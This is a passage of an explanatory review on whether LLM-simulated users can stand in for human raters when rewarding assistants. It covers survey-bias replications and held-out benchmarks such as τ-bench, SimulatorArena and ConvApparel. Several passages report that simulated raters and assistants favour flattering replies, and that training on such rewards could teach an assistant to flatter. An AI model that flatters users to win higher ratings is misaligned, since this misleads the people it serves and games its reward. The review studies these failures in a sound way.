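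The success of GPT-4 on unpublished experiments also counts against the strong version of the argument. But an unpublished experiment may still be a familiar one. A new study of how to word a political message, for example, may closely resemble many earlier ones. Lehr and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. These findings suggest that simulators can predict new experiments of a familiar kind but become unreliable as the situation gets less familiar. This is a particular problem for reward, because training keeps producing replies that no earlier assistant wrote.

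Schröder and colleagues also cite the practical objection that if researchers have to check every new simulation against people, they might as well use the people's answers and skip the simulation. This is hard to dispute for a single psychology experiment, but much less persuasive for training, where a developer may need ratings of hundreds of thousands of replies. A panel could rate a few thousand of them, chosen to include the strangest, and the simulator would still save most of the work.

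## Mood, question order and wording as test cases

People's ratings depend partly on things unrelated to the assistant, such as their mood, the previous question or the order of the answers on the screen. Psychologists have studied these influences for decades, and their results could be used to check whether simulated ratings change when people's do. However, several of the most famous effects have shrunk or disappeared in larger studies, so a simulator that reproduces one of them may be repeating textbook descriptions rather than predicting how people respond.

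### Mood and weather

In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore tested whether mood changes how satisfied people say they are with their lives. In the first experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event and then rated their lives. In the second, interviewers phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in a better mood reported higher satisfaction in both experiments, but the effect of a rainy day disappeared when interviewers first drew attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people treat their current feelings as evidence about their lives unless they notice another cause for those feelings.

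The phone experiment had six conditions (two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call), with about 14 people in each. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two groups of that size is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. A study this small can detect only large effects and tends to overestimate their size.

Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, looked for the weather effect in interviews with more than a million Americans over five years. Most weather conditions had no relationship with life satisfaction, and the few significant effects were tiny. Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, repeated the mood experiments nine times with 2,046 people in total. Most of these experiments found no significant effect, and the rest found much smaller effects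 than the earlier research had.

The evidence is mixed. *How weather conditions affect well-being*, a 2025 review, cites a German survey that also found higher life satisfaction on sunny days. But the review also presents the 1983 result as established, and language models learn from a lot of text that does the same.

The best current estimate of the effect on reported life satisfaction is close to zero for weather and small for induced mood. Mood may have more influence on ratings of an assistant, because people have fairly settled views of their lives but not of a five-minute chat. In a meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi (2005), answers to a single life-satisfaction question correlated at about 0.50 with answers a year later.

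No one appears to have published a direct test of whether mood changes simulated users' ratings of an assistant as it changes people's. The nearest evidence is about predicting life satisfaction. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models the characteristics of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. All the methods made their largest errors for people who rated their lives 4 or lower, and the language models did especially badly there. This weakness matters for simulated raters because developers most need feedback from dissatisfied users.

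The models also exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction, while underestimating the importance of income and of feeling free. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that models rely on how often people write about two things together. In one experiment, they gave the models fake research linking satisfaction to absurd experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices. Three of the four models then applied the finding to similar descriptions that the research hadn't mentioned. A model that does this with a paper in its prompt could plausibly do the same with a famous paper in its training data.

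A simulator told that its user has had an awful day might rate everything lower. But language models are poor at sounding miserable. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) scored the happiness of the words in written answers and found an average of 5.99 for simulated people and 5.60 for real ones. These tendencies have opposite effects, so it's hard to guess which way a simulator would err.

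### A specific question before a general one

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the general question came first (a correlation of −0.12), but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. The usual explanation is that asking about dating first brings it to mind, so it counts for more in the general answer. A survey about an assistant could have the same problem if it asks about speed just before overall satisfaction.

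Schwarz, Strack and Mai found a similar result in 1991 with questions about people's relationships and their lives as a whole. The correlation was 0.32 with the general question first and 0.67 with the specific one first. Researchers compare two correlations with Cohen's q:

q = atanh(r, specific first) − atanh(r, general first)

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, stretches the scale near 1 so that equal differences are about equally easy to detect. Here q is 0.81 − 0.33 = 0.48.

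That estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.88. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology findings with large samples, got a q of −0.07, with an interval from −0.12 to −0.02. This is a slight effect in the opposite direction, equivalent to the correlation falling from 0.44 to 0.38. On his blog, Replication Index, Schimmack argues that strong order effects come from a few studies by Schwarz and Strack themselves, and he cites his meta-analysis with Oishi, which found much weaker effects elsewhere. Schimmack is a party to the dispute, but the Many Labs 2 result supports his argument.

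Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, put the same two questions to GPT-3.5 in about 1,000 runs. The model didn't reproduce the famous order effect (q = 0.06, interval −0.07 to 0.18). But the correlation between its two answers was negative. Simulated people who were happier with their relationships were less satisfied with their lives, unlike the real participants in either study. A developer who compared only the order effects could easily have missed this.

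Question order does matter in some surveys. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest:

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore honest | 68% | 60% |

Gore's lead was 18 points when each man was rated by the people asked about him first, but only 3 points when each was rated by the people asked about him second. A developer could expect something similar when users rate two assistants one after the other.

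The poll also fits a regularity called the QQ equality. The share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other is nearly the same in both orders (0.221 and 0.225 here), even though the individual percentages change. Earlier researchers found this in 72 datasets, so it offers a check on a simulator beyond the size of the order effect.

Kang tried the check on a small Qwen model but learned little from it, because the model's answers were almost deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. If a simulated user always says yes regardless of question order, the absence of an order effect is no evidence that it resembles people. Kang recommends first checking that the answers vary.

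A simulator can also be too sensitive to question order even if it matches people when both orders are pooled. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, a Qwen model passed a test of equivalence with people on the main measure of how proximity affected answers. Swapping the questions about nearby and distant housing changed the model's result by 0.37 and people's by only 0.04. This evidence is only suggestive, because the human figure was uncertain by about 0.2 either way and the study didn't directly test the difference between the model and people.

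### The best and last moments

When people look back on an experience, they seem to give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, people did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it involved more pain in total.

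According to the peak-end rule, a person's overall rating of an experience is roughly the average of their ratings of its most intense moment and its last one, and duration hardly matters. This effect has held up better than the mood and order effects. In a meta-analysis, *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of about 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's overall ratings. But the plain average of all the moments correlated with overall ratings about as strongly, so the result doesn't show that people ignore the other moments.

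To separate the two explanations, a developer can move a bad moment without changing anything else. Suppose an assistant handles five unrelated requests, four of them well (4 out of 5) and one badly (1 out of 5):

| Position of the bad reply | Average of all five | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The developer would show both versions to people and simulated raters and compare how far each group's overall rating falls when the bad reply comes last. The requests have to be unrelated, because otherwise a bad ending might also mean the user left without an answer.

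Some simulated raters can't give extra weight to the end of a conversation because of how their developers calculate the reward. Naous and colleagues average the ratings over the conversation, so a bad reply lowers the reward by the same amount wherever it comes, unless it changes the ratings of later replies. If people do care more about endings, an assistant trained this way has too little incentive to end well. A rater that gives endings more weight than people do would create too much incentive, and might teach the assistant to write elaborate goodbyes.

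### The order of the answer options

Krosnick and Alwin (1987) studied a survey in which people chose the most important qualities for a child from a printed list of 13. People chose a quality more often when it was near the top of the list than when it was near the bottom. People who hear the options read aloud tend to favour the last ones instead, so a developer should compare simulated users with human results from a survey that presents the options in the same way. Both effects are generally modest.

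The matching test reverses the options for half of the simulated users, then converts the answers back to the original scale. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues did this with nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), as part of a larger study of five biases known from surveys. Three models changed their answers in the direction expected of people, four in the opposite direction, and two showed no significant change. No model behaved like people on all five biases. How well a model matched people's overall opinions was also a poor guide to whether it shared their biases.

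Williams and colleagues used a small model to simulate survey respondents and found that reversing the order of the answer options changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a five-point rating scale, a larger change than most improvements to an assistant could produce. In every group, the model favoured options near the end of the list.

Results for newer models are mixed. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first option gained only about 2 points on average, and most order effects were small. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which leaned towards the first option by up to 16 points when it restated its view openly, and towards the last by up to 23 points when it answered yes or no. So a developer can't assume that a correction measured with one question format will work with another.

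Simulated users' answers may be wrong even when question order has little effect on them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave simulated people played by GPT-6 Sol the questions from two human surveys. Their answers differed from the population's by an average of 31 points in the original order and 33 points in a random order. On one question, 98.8% of simulated people put one particular housing policy in their top two, compared with 33.7% of real people.

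The usual remedy for order bias is to present each order half of the time and average the results, as Williams and colleagues did. This removes the bias from the average but can't give the model an opinion it lacks. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports earlier work in which correcting for the order and labels of the options moved models' survey answers closer to an even split. If a simulated rater's scores become nearly even once the order is balanced, its apparent preferences came mostly from the order.

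### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with almost any statement, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) describes an experiment in which about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. When other people were given the reverse statement, that social conditions were more to blame, about 57% agreed. A common estimate is that acquiescence bias adds around 10% to agreement.

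Six of the nine models tested by Tjuatja and colleagues agreed significantly more often when the question invited agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that ...?"), as people tend to. The researchers also tried changes that people mostly ignore, such as misspellings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the inviting wording changed answers by about 6 points, while scrambling letters inside words changed them by as much as 29. A test of wording therefore needs a harmless change for comparison, because a model may be reacting to any change. The study relied on known human tendencies rather than giving people the altered questions, so it can't show whether the effects in models were similar in size to those in people.

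Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that "Wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous, and tested plainer wordings on five newer models. The models answered questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. The neutral version offered two options, and the other versions turned the first option into a yes-or-no question. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

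His counts support a different reading. The table gives the share of English answers that accepted the first option, which means answering "no" when the question was "Do you disagree ...?":

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it ...?" | "Do you agree ...?" | "Do you disagree ...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
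| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

The last column is lower than the first for every model. A preference for the word "no" would have made it higher, because "no" there means accepting the option. The models seem to reject whatever statement the question contains, which is the opposite of acquiescence. Braun compared the number of "no" answers in the last version with the number of neutral answers that rejected the option, which made "no" look more popular than it was. The neutral version also named the accepted option first, so a preference for first options could explain part of the gap.

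On either reading, the models didn't share people's tendency to agree. But they were judging documents rather than playing users, so the study doesn't show how a simulated customer would respond to "Do you agree that the assistant was helpful?" If the customer behaved like these models, that wording would raise people's ratings and lower simulated ones, creating a gap that a neutral question might remove.

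### A two-by-two test of mood and question order

A developer can test mood and question order together by crossing them, so that each person gets one of two moods and one of two orders. The test follows the general procedure for repeating an experiment, with some additions:

1. Two thousand people each talk to the assistant about a problem of their own.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, then describe a recent happy event and the other half a sad one. The instructions present this as a separate task.
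3. Within each half, a random half rate the assistant's speed and then their overall satisfaction, both from 1 to 5. The others answer in the reverse order.
4. Everyone reports their current mood at the end, to confirm that the writing task changed it.
5. The simulated rater reads each real conversation and goes through steps 2 to 4 in all four conditions, making 8,000 runs.

The mood task comes after the conversation so that mood can affect only the rating. A sad person might otherwise write different messages and get different replies. The simulated rater should write about an event, as the human raters do, because telling it "you are in a bad mood" practically tells it what to answer. Its description should include both a happy and a sad event in every condition, so that the writing task doesn't change which person it simulates.

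The developer then calculates four quantities for people and for the simulator:

- mood effect = average satisfaction after happy events − average after sad events
- order effect = average satisfaction with speed first − average with satisfaction first
- interaction = mood effect with satisfaction first − mood effect with speed first
- q = the change in the correlation between the two ratings, as defined above

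The interaction matters because a question about speed may direct people's attention back to the conversation and away from their mood.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the 95% intervals for people extend about 0.10 points either side for the mood and order effects, 0.19 for the interaction and 0.09 for q. Before running the test, the developer chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference from people that would be harmless, say 0.20 points for the mood effect. The simulator matches people on that effect if the whole 95% interval for the difference between its effect and theirs lies between −0.20 and 0.20. With these sample sizes the interval extends about 0.11 points either side, so the two estimates have to be within about 0.09 of each other. The same margin would be too small for the interaction, because the human estimate alone is uncertain by nearly 0.20 points.

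Suppose the test produces these results for people and three simulators:

| | People | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood effect, in points | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| q | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| Standard deviation of satisfaction | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Simulator A fails because it reproduces the classic findings, and the people in this panel don't behave that way. Simulator B matches on everything in the table. Simulator C has the right mood effect and nearly the right q, but only because it gives almost everyone the same rating, and its two ratings correlate in the wrong direction. The definition of a match therefore has to include the correlation and the spread.

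If people's ratings did depend heavily on mood, a simulator without that effect would fail the test, though whether a reward should reflect people's bad moods is a separate question.

Two small additions make the results easier to interpret. One is a fifth group of simulated raters who see the same questions with a few misspellings, which shows how much their ratings shift when nothing relevant has changed. The other is to ask everyone at the end how satisfied they are with their lives. Based on the large studies, mood should have little or no effect on the answers, so a simulator that shows a full-point drop after a sad event is probably repeating the 1983 result.

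## Held-out comparisons with real users and raters

The experiments on mood, wording and question order each test one influence on ratings. A developer also needs to know whether a simulated rater predicts what people think of ordinary conversations, particularly ones not used to build it. The developer holds out some of the human data, builds the rater from the rest, and compares its predictions with the held-out ratings. How much a good result proves depends on what the developer held out.

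### What to hold out

| Held out | What the test can show |
|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether the rater can fill gaps for people, tasks and assistants already in its data |
| People | Whether it works for users who weren't in the panel |
| Tasks | Whether it works for subjects and requests that weren't in the panel's conversations |
| Assistants | Whether its ratings match people's when an assistant behaves in unfamiliar ways |
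| Later dates | Whether it still works once users, their habits and the news have changed |

Holding out ratings at random is the easiest split and the weakest test. Suppose 1,000 people each rate five conversations, and the developer holds out a random fifth of the ratings. For any held-out rating, the probability that the same person's other four ratings are also held out is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Almost every held-out rating would therefore come from someone who also appears in the remaining data, so the test would provide almost no evidence about new people.

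To test the rater on new people, the developer has to set aside all the data from some people, and likewise for new tasks and new assistants. If the 5,000 conversations are spread evenly across people, tasks and assistants, holding out a fifth of each leaves 51% of the conversations (0.8³) for building the rater and only 40 conversations (0.2³ × 5,000) that are new in all three respects.

Testing on data from later dates matters because users change. Among the people Kirk and colleagues surveyed again after two years, daily use of language models had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Their views on how an AI should behave had changed much less. When shown what they had written about this in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. A simulated rater built from old data might therefore misjudge what users now ask for, even if it still captures what they value.

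Information can also leak through the simulator's instructions. If the developer describes the simulated user with details from the conversation whose rating the simulator has to predict, that conversation isn't really held out.

### One conversation or the average of many

A simulator can predict which of several assistants people like best while being nearly useless at predicting how one conversation went. Suppose that each side's ratings consist of an assistant's general quality, on which people and the simulator agree perfectly, and a remainder that differs from conversation to conversation, on which they don't agree at all. If V is the variance in quality between assistants, N is the variance of the remainder and each assistant has n conversations, the correlation between the two sides' averages is

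r = V / (V + N/n)

With V = 1 and N = 9, the correlation is 0.10 for single conversations (n = 1), 0.92 with 100 conversations per assistant, and 0.98 with 500. The correlation rises because averaging removes the simulator's errors, and at 500 conversations nearly all of them are gone.

A developer choosing between finished assistants needs agreement on averages, but that agreement is much less reassuring for a reward source. One common training method runs several conversations from the same starting point and reinforces those that receive higher rewards than the others; Naous and colleagues ran eight at a time. All eight come from the same policy, so a rater that can only distinguish between assistants would provide no useful signal.

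A simulated rater that often disagrees with people on single conversations may still be usable. People's ratings contain noise and personal taste, which limit how closely any rater can match them. Training also averages over many conversations, so random errors mostly slow it down. A single correlation can't distinguish random errors from errors that favour a particular kind of reply.

### Twins of 530 people

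In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the gap between the two kinds of agreement was very large. Participants talked to four assistants without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a version trained on ratings pooled from the earlier panel
- a version that also learned each participant's individual preferences
- a Llama model that received a written description of the participant instead of further training

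Participants ranked the four assistants after each round of conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and own account of how an AI should behave. In one version of the test, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it talked with all four assistants itself, following the same instructions about the topic, and then ranked them.

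The researchers used each set of rankings to estimate how popular each assistant was overall. The simulated and human estimates correlated at 0.99 when the simulators read people's conversations and 0.98 when they had their own conversations. But each correlation is based on only four assistants. If those four were a random sample of possible assistants, the 95% interval around 0.98 would run from about 0.33 to nearly 1. The simulators that read people's conversations also swapped the top two assistants, though this is a small mistake because people barely preferred one to the other.

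For individual rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ. Four assistants make six pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random rankings would average. Across 1,855 sets of four conversations, the results were:

| Compared with the person's ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the same order (approx.) | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
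| Simulator reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Simulator holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Naming the same assistant every time is a better baseline than random ranking. The reported odds imply that the individually trained assistant was people's favourite in about a third of cases. Always naming it would have done as well as the simulators that held their own conversations, without using any information about the person.

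The third row is a demanding comparison because participants rated and ranked the same conversations in one sitting. They would probably agree with themselves less after a few weeks. The row also measures how well a simulator stands in for one person. A developer who wants a reward that suits users in general would learn more by asking other people to rank the same transcripts and comparing their rankings with the participants'.

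Some of the disagreement came from the order in which the simulators saw the assistants. The researchers randomised the order, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 25% of the time. People came close to that, slightly favouring the last position (28.6%). Simulators that read people's conversations chose the first position 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. For simulators that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Randomising protects the overall ranking from this bias, but the individual judgements remain very noisy. Averaging over several orders would help, as would rating each conversation separately.

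People and simulators were both more likely to rank longer, more specific and more flattering conversations first, and to about the same degree. Sharing people's weakness for flattery makes the simulators more realistic, but using them as a source of reward could also encourage a model to flatter. Simulators were less favorable than people toward assistants that tried to build a personal relationship.

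### How the simulated conversations differed

The drop in τ from 0.22 to 0.11 suggests that much went wrong before the ranking began. GPT-4o chose safe, familiar subjects such as remote work, work–life balance and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events that happened after the model's training data ended. Conversations also varied less between simulated users than between real ones, especially on emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations differed most.

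Another language model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and easy agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Repeating the profile word for word | 1.36 | 3.62 |

The assistants also gave more specific, opinionated and flattering replies to simulated users than to people. Even a simulated rater that makes no mistakes can therefore be judging different assistant behaviour from what people see.

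The differences also affected how conversations developed. Kirk and colleagues scored every message for flattery and checked whether one side's flattery predicted the other's in the next turn. When real people talked to assistants, more flattery from either side was followed by more from the other. With simulated users, more flattery from the user was followed by *less* from the assistant. The effects were small in each turn. Still, if people and assistants tend to make each other more flattering, an assistant trained against this simulator would get little practice at stopping it.

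These results are all for GPT-4o with a profile in its instructions, which is a common method but an old model. The researchers acknowledge this and point to newer simulators trained to behave like users. The comparison doesn't show how well those would perform.

### The τ-bench customers

Zhou and colleagues compared many more simulators, on narrower tasks. They used τ-bench, a standard test in which an assistant deals with airline and retail customers and can look up and change records. A total of 451 people played customers in three separate batches. Each batch covered the same 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. Thirty-one simulators then attempted the same tasks with the same assistant.

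The researchers' index averages six scores, each out of 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcomes + ratings) / 6

The first four concern what users write. Style covers such things as politeness and message length, information covers how much users reveal and how early, clarification covers doubts and questions, and reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Each score averages several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

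200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 48. Very short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7.

To compare outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap between the assistant's success rates with people and with the simulator. To compare ratings, they had people and language models answer the same survey about the same conversations. The score is 100 minus the average difference between their answers, expressed as a percentage of the scale. The human column below compares the batches of people with one another.

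| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 22.1 | 44.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 48.9 |
| Reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 56.9 | 45.3 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 89.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 75.1 |
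| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **73.5** | **61.8** | **61.7** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. Newer and more capable models were often worse, so a developer can't improve a simulator just by upgrading the model behind it.

The index is a poor guide for choosing a reward source, because ratings account for only a sixth of it. Claude 3 Haiku had the best rating score of all the simulators but one of the lower indexes. The rating scores are also less impressive than they look. In the panel from the earlier worked example, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 25% of the ratings were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. A rater that gave every conversation a 4 would be off by 1.05 points on average, or 26% of the scale, and so would score 74 without reading anything. The real survey had different questions and answers, but a constant answer's score there would be worth knowing.

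The human rating score of 97.4 looks suspiciously high. One step on a five-point scale is 25% of the range, so individual ratings would rarely differ by as little as 2.6% on average. The score more likely reflects averages over whole batches. If the score for individual people were 75 instead, the human index would fall only to about 89. The overall gap would remain, though the gap in ratings might disappear.

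The direction of the simulators' errors is clearer. The researchers examined GPT-5.1, whose rating score was near the average. It rated the same conversations more generously than people had, by 18% of the scale for overall quality and 55% for how human the assistant seemed. It also rated its willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task. We can't tell from these figures whether the inflation was uniform, which would make it harmless in training, but a reward based on how human the assistant seems would need more checking than one based on task success.

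Simulated customers were also easier for the assistant to help. It succeeded with 63.6% of people, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

Replacing the simulated rater with the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, doesn't solve the problem. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check also gives only a pass or fail, so it can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal of a request that company policy rules out. The survey gave people a separate answer for such refusals.

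Zhou and colleagues then tried to correct GPT-5-mini's behaviour by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 of the tasks, it became less polite, which was an improvement. But the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tried only one prompt on a small sample, so better instructions might still work.

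The study has two limitations that bear on held-out testing. First, the researchers reran five of the simulators with a second assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had no people talk to it. The simulators came out in much the same order, which shows that the index is stable, but the check doesn't test whether simulators react to an unfamiliar assistant as people would. Second, a language model decided which human conversations were good enough to keep. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject terse or careless customers, the panel would be a little closer to the simulators than real customers are.

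Much of the same team later trained its own simulator. For *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources and used them to train models to behave like people rather than assistants. On the τ-bench tasks, which weren't part of the training, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.2 for reaction, compared with 93.5 for people. None of the 31 earlier simulators had scored above 88.1.

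That is real progress on one part of the index, but the reaction score only counts certain words and phrases anywhere in a conversation. It doesn't depend on whether the assistant had just made a mistake, so a simulator could express frustration as often as people do overall and still express it at the wrong moments.

### SimulatorArena

Task instructions limit how much a panelist can care about the result. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 participants had more choice. They picked a maths problem to be tutored on or a document to write, worked on it with one of nine assistants for more than 20 minutes on average, and then rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The study collected 909 rated conversations, 450 about maths and 459 about documents.

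For each one, a simulated user (GPT-4o) held a new conversation with the same assistant on the same problem or topic. A second copy of GPT-4o rated the result. The researchers mainly compared averages over 27 groups per task, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or with each type of document, with about 17 conversations in a group. The rank correlations with people's ratings were:

| What GPT-4o rated | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
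|---|---|---|
| People's own conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Conversations by simulated users with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Conversations by simulated users without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |

As with the twins, agreement was better when the model judged real conversations than when it judged simulated ones. Some loss of agreement is unavoidable, since two people can have quite different experiences with the same assistant. In document writing, two participants with the same topic and assistant gave different ratings 78.5% of the time, and their ratings were more than one point apart 41.9% of the time.

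The improvement from adding a profile is large, but it's doubtful how much of it would carry over to new users. The researchers had GPT-4o extract each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulator was meant to reproduce. A profile could include how long the person's messages were, how they gave feedback, and what they wanted from the document. The rating was hidden, but the profile may have revealed some of what caused it, because feedback partly depends on how well the assistant is doing. For example, a student who received three confusing explanations might come across as someone who complains a lot, and a simulator with that profile would then complain to the same assistant.

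A cleaner test would build the profile from one of the person's conversations and use it to predict their rating of another conversation, preferably one with a different assistant.

### Simulators trained to rate

Naous and colleagues used the 909 conversations for a stricter test of the simulators they had trained to write a private evaluation before each message. The training data came from public logs of conversations with ChatGPT. The SimulatorArena conversations were new in every important way, with different people, two specific tasks, and assistants that included Claude, Llama, Mistral and Phi models. Their simulators read each real conversation and rated the assistant after every reply. The researchers averaged these ratings and correlated the average with the person's rating, one conversation at a time:

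| Model | Instructed to play the user | Trained with private evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.34 | 0.39 |

If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.40 would mean putting two randomly chosen conversations in the same order as people about 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a correlation of 0.25.

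Training helped all six models, but the gain was statistically significant only for the smaller two in each family. The instructed models improved with size while the trained ones stayed around 0.39. The plateau may come from noise in people's ratings, or from the training data, in which another model guessed the ratings. Either way, the table gives no reason to expect trained models to do much better than the most capable instructed models.

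Even these single-conversation correlations may partly reflect differences between assistants. The Phi-3 models, for instance, got much lower ratings than the others for document writing, so part of a rater's 0.40 correlation could come from recognising a weak assistant. The correlation among conversations with the same assistant would be more relevant for training.

Naous and colleagues also tested the simulators on 4,000 conversations held out from the ChatGPT logs. The correlations were slightly higher there, at 0.39 to 0.45 for the trained Gemma models. But the "true" ratings were Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates, so the test mainly measures how well a small model has learned to imitate Gemini. A 12-billion-parameter simulator trained to produce only the rating matched those estimates slightly better than one trained to produce the whole private evaluation (0.447 against 0.426), but its messages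 were less like people's. Improving how a simulator writes can apparently make its ratings slightly worse.

The researchers then used the ratings as reward to train a small assistant, and had Gemini check its answers to 1,024 tasks against a list of requirements. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 40.5% after training on ratings from the instructed 4-billion-parameter Gemma simulator, and 41.4% after training on ratings from the trained simulator. Although the trained simulator agreed with people clearly better than the instructed one, using it made hardly any difference to the assistant by this measure. People might have noticed a difference that Gemini's check missed, or the assistant's training may have been too short for the simulator's faults to matter much.

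### An assistant the simulator has never met

None of these comparisons tests the effect of changing only the assistant. The SimulatorArena test changed the people, the tasks and the assistants at once, so a low correlation could have several causes. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) designed an experiment in which only the assistant changes.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a summary for Google's research blog, reports more than 4,000 conversations, with nearly 15,000 turns in total, in which participants shopped for clothes with an assistant that recommended items. Each request went at random to one of two assistants, without the participants' knowledge. One was helpful and used a good search engine. The other was designed to misread keywords, drift slightly off topic and search badly.

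After each conversation, participants went back through it and reported how satisfied, frustrated and likely to buy they had been at each turn. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a later project that repeated the procedure, describes the chat window switching to a rating mode in which nobody could add messages. Rating afterwards avoids interrupting the shopping, but participants already know how the conversation ended when they rate its beginning. A simulator that rates each reply as it arrives has not seen the ending, so a fair comparison would have it rate afterwards too.

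The test then had three steps:

1. The researchers built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant.
2. Each simulator held 300 conversations with the good assistant and 300 with the poor one.
3. The researchers checked whether simulated users became more frustrated and less satisfied with the poor assistant, as people had.

They compared three ways of building a simulator from Gemini models. The first used instructions alone. The second also looked up similar human conversations at each turn and showed them to the model as examples. The third fine-tuned the model on the conversations.

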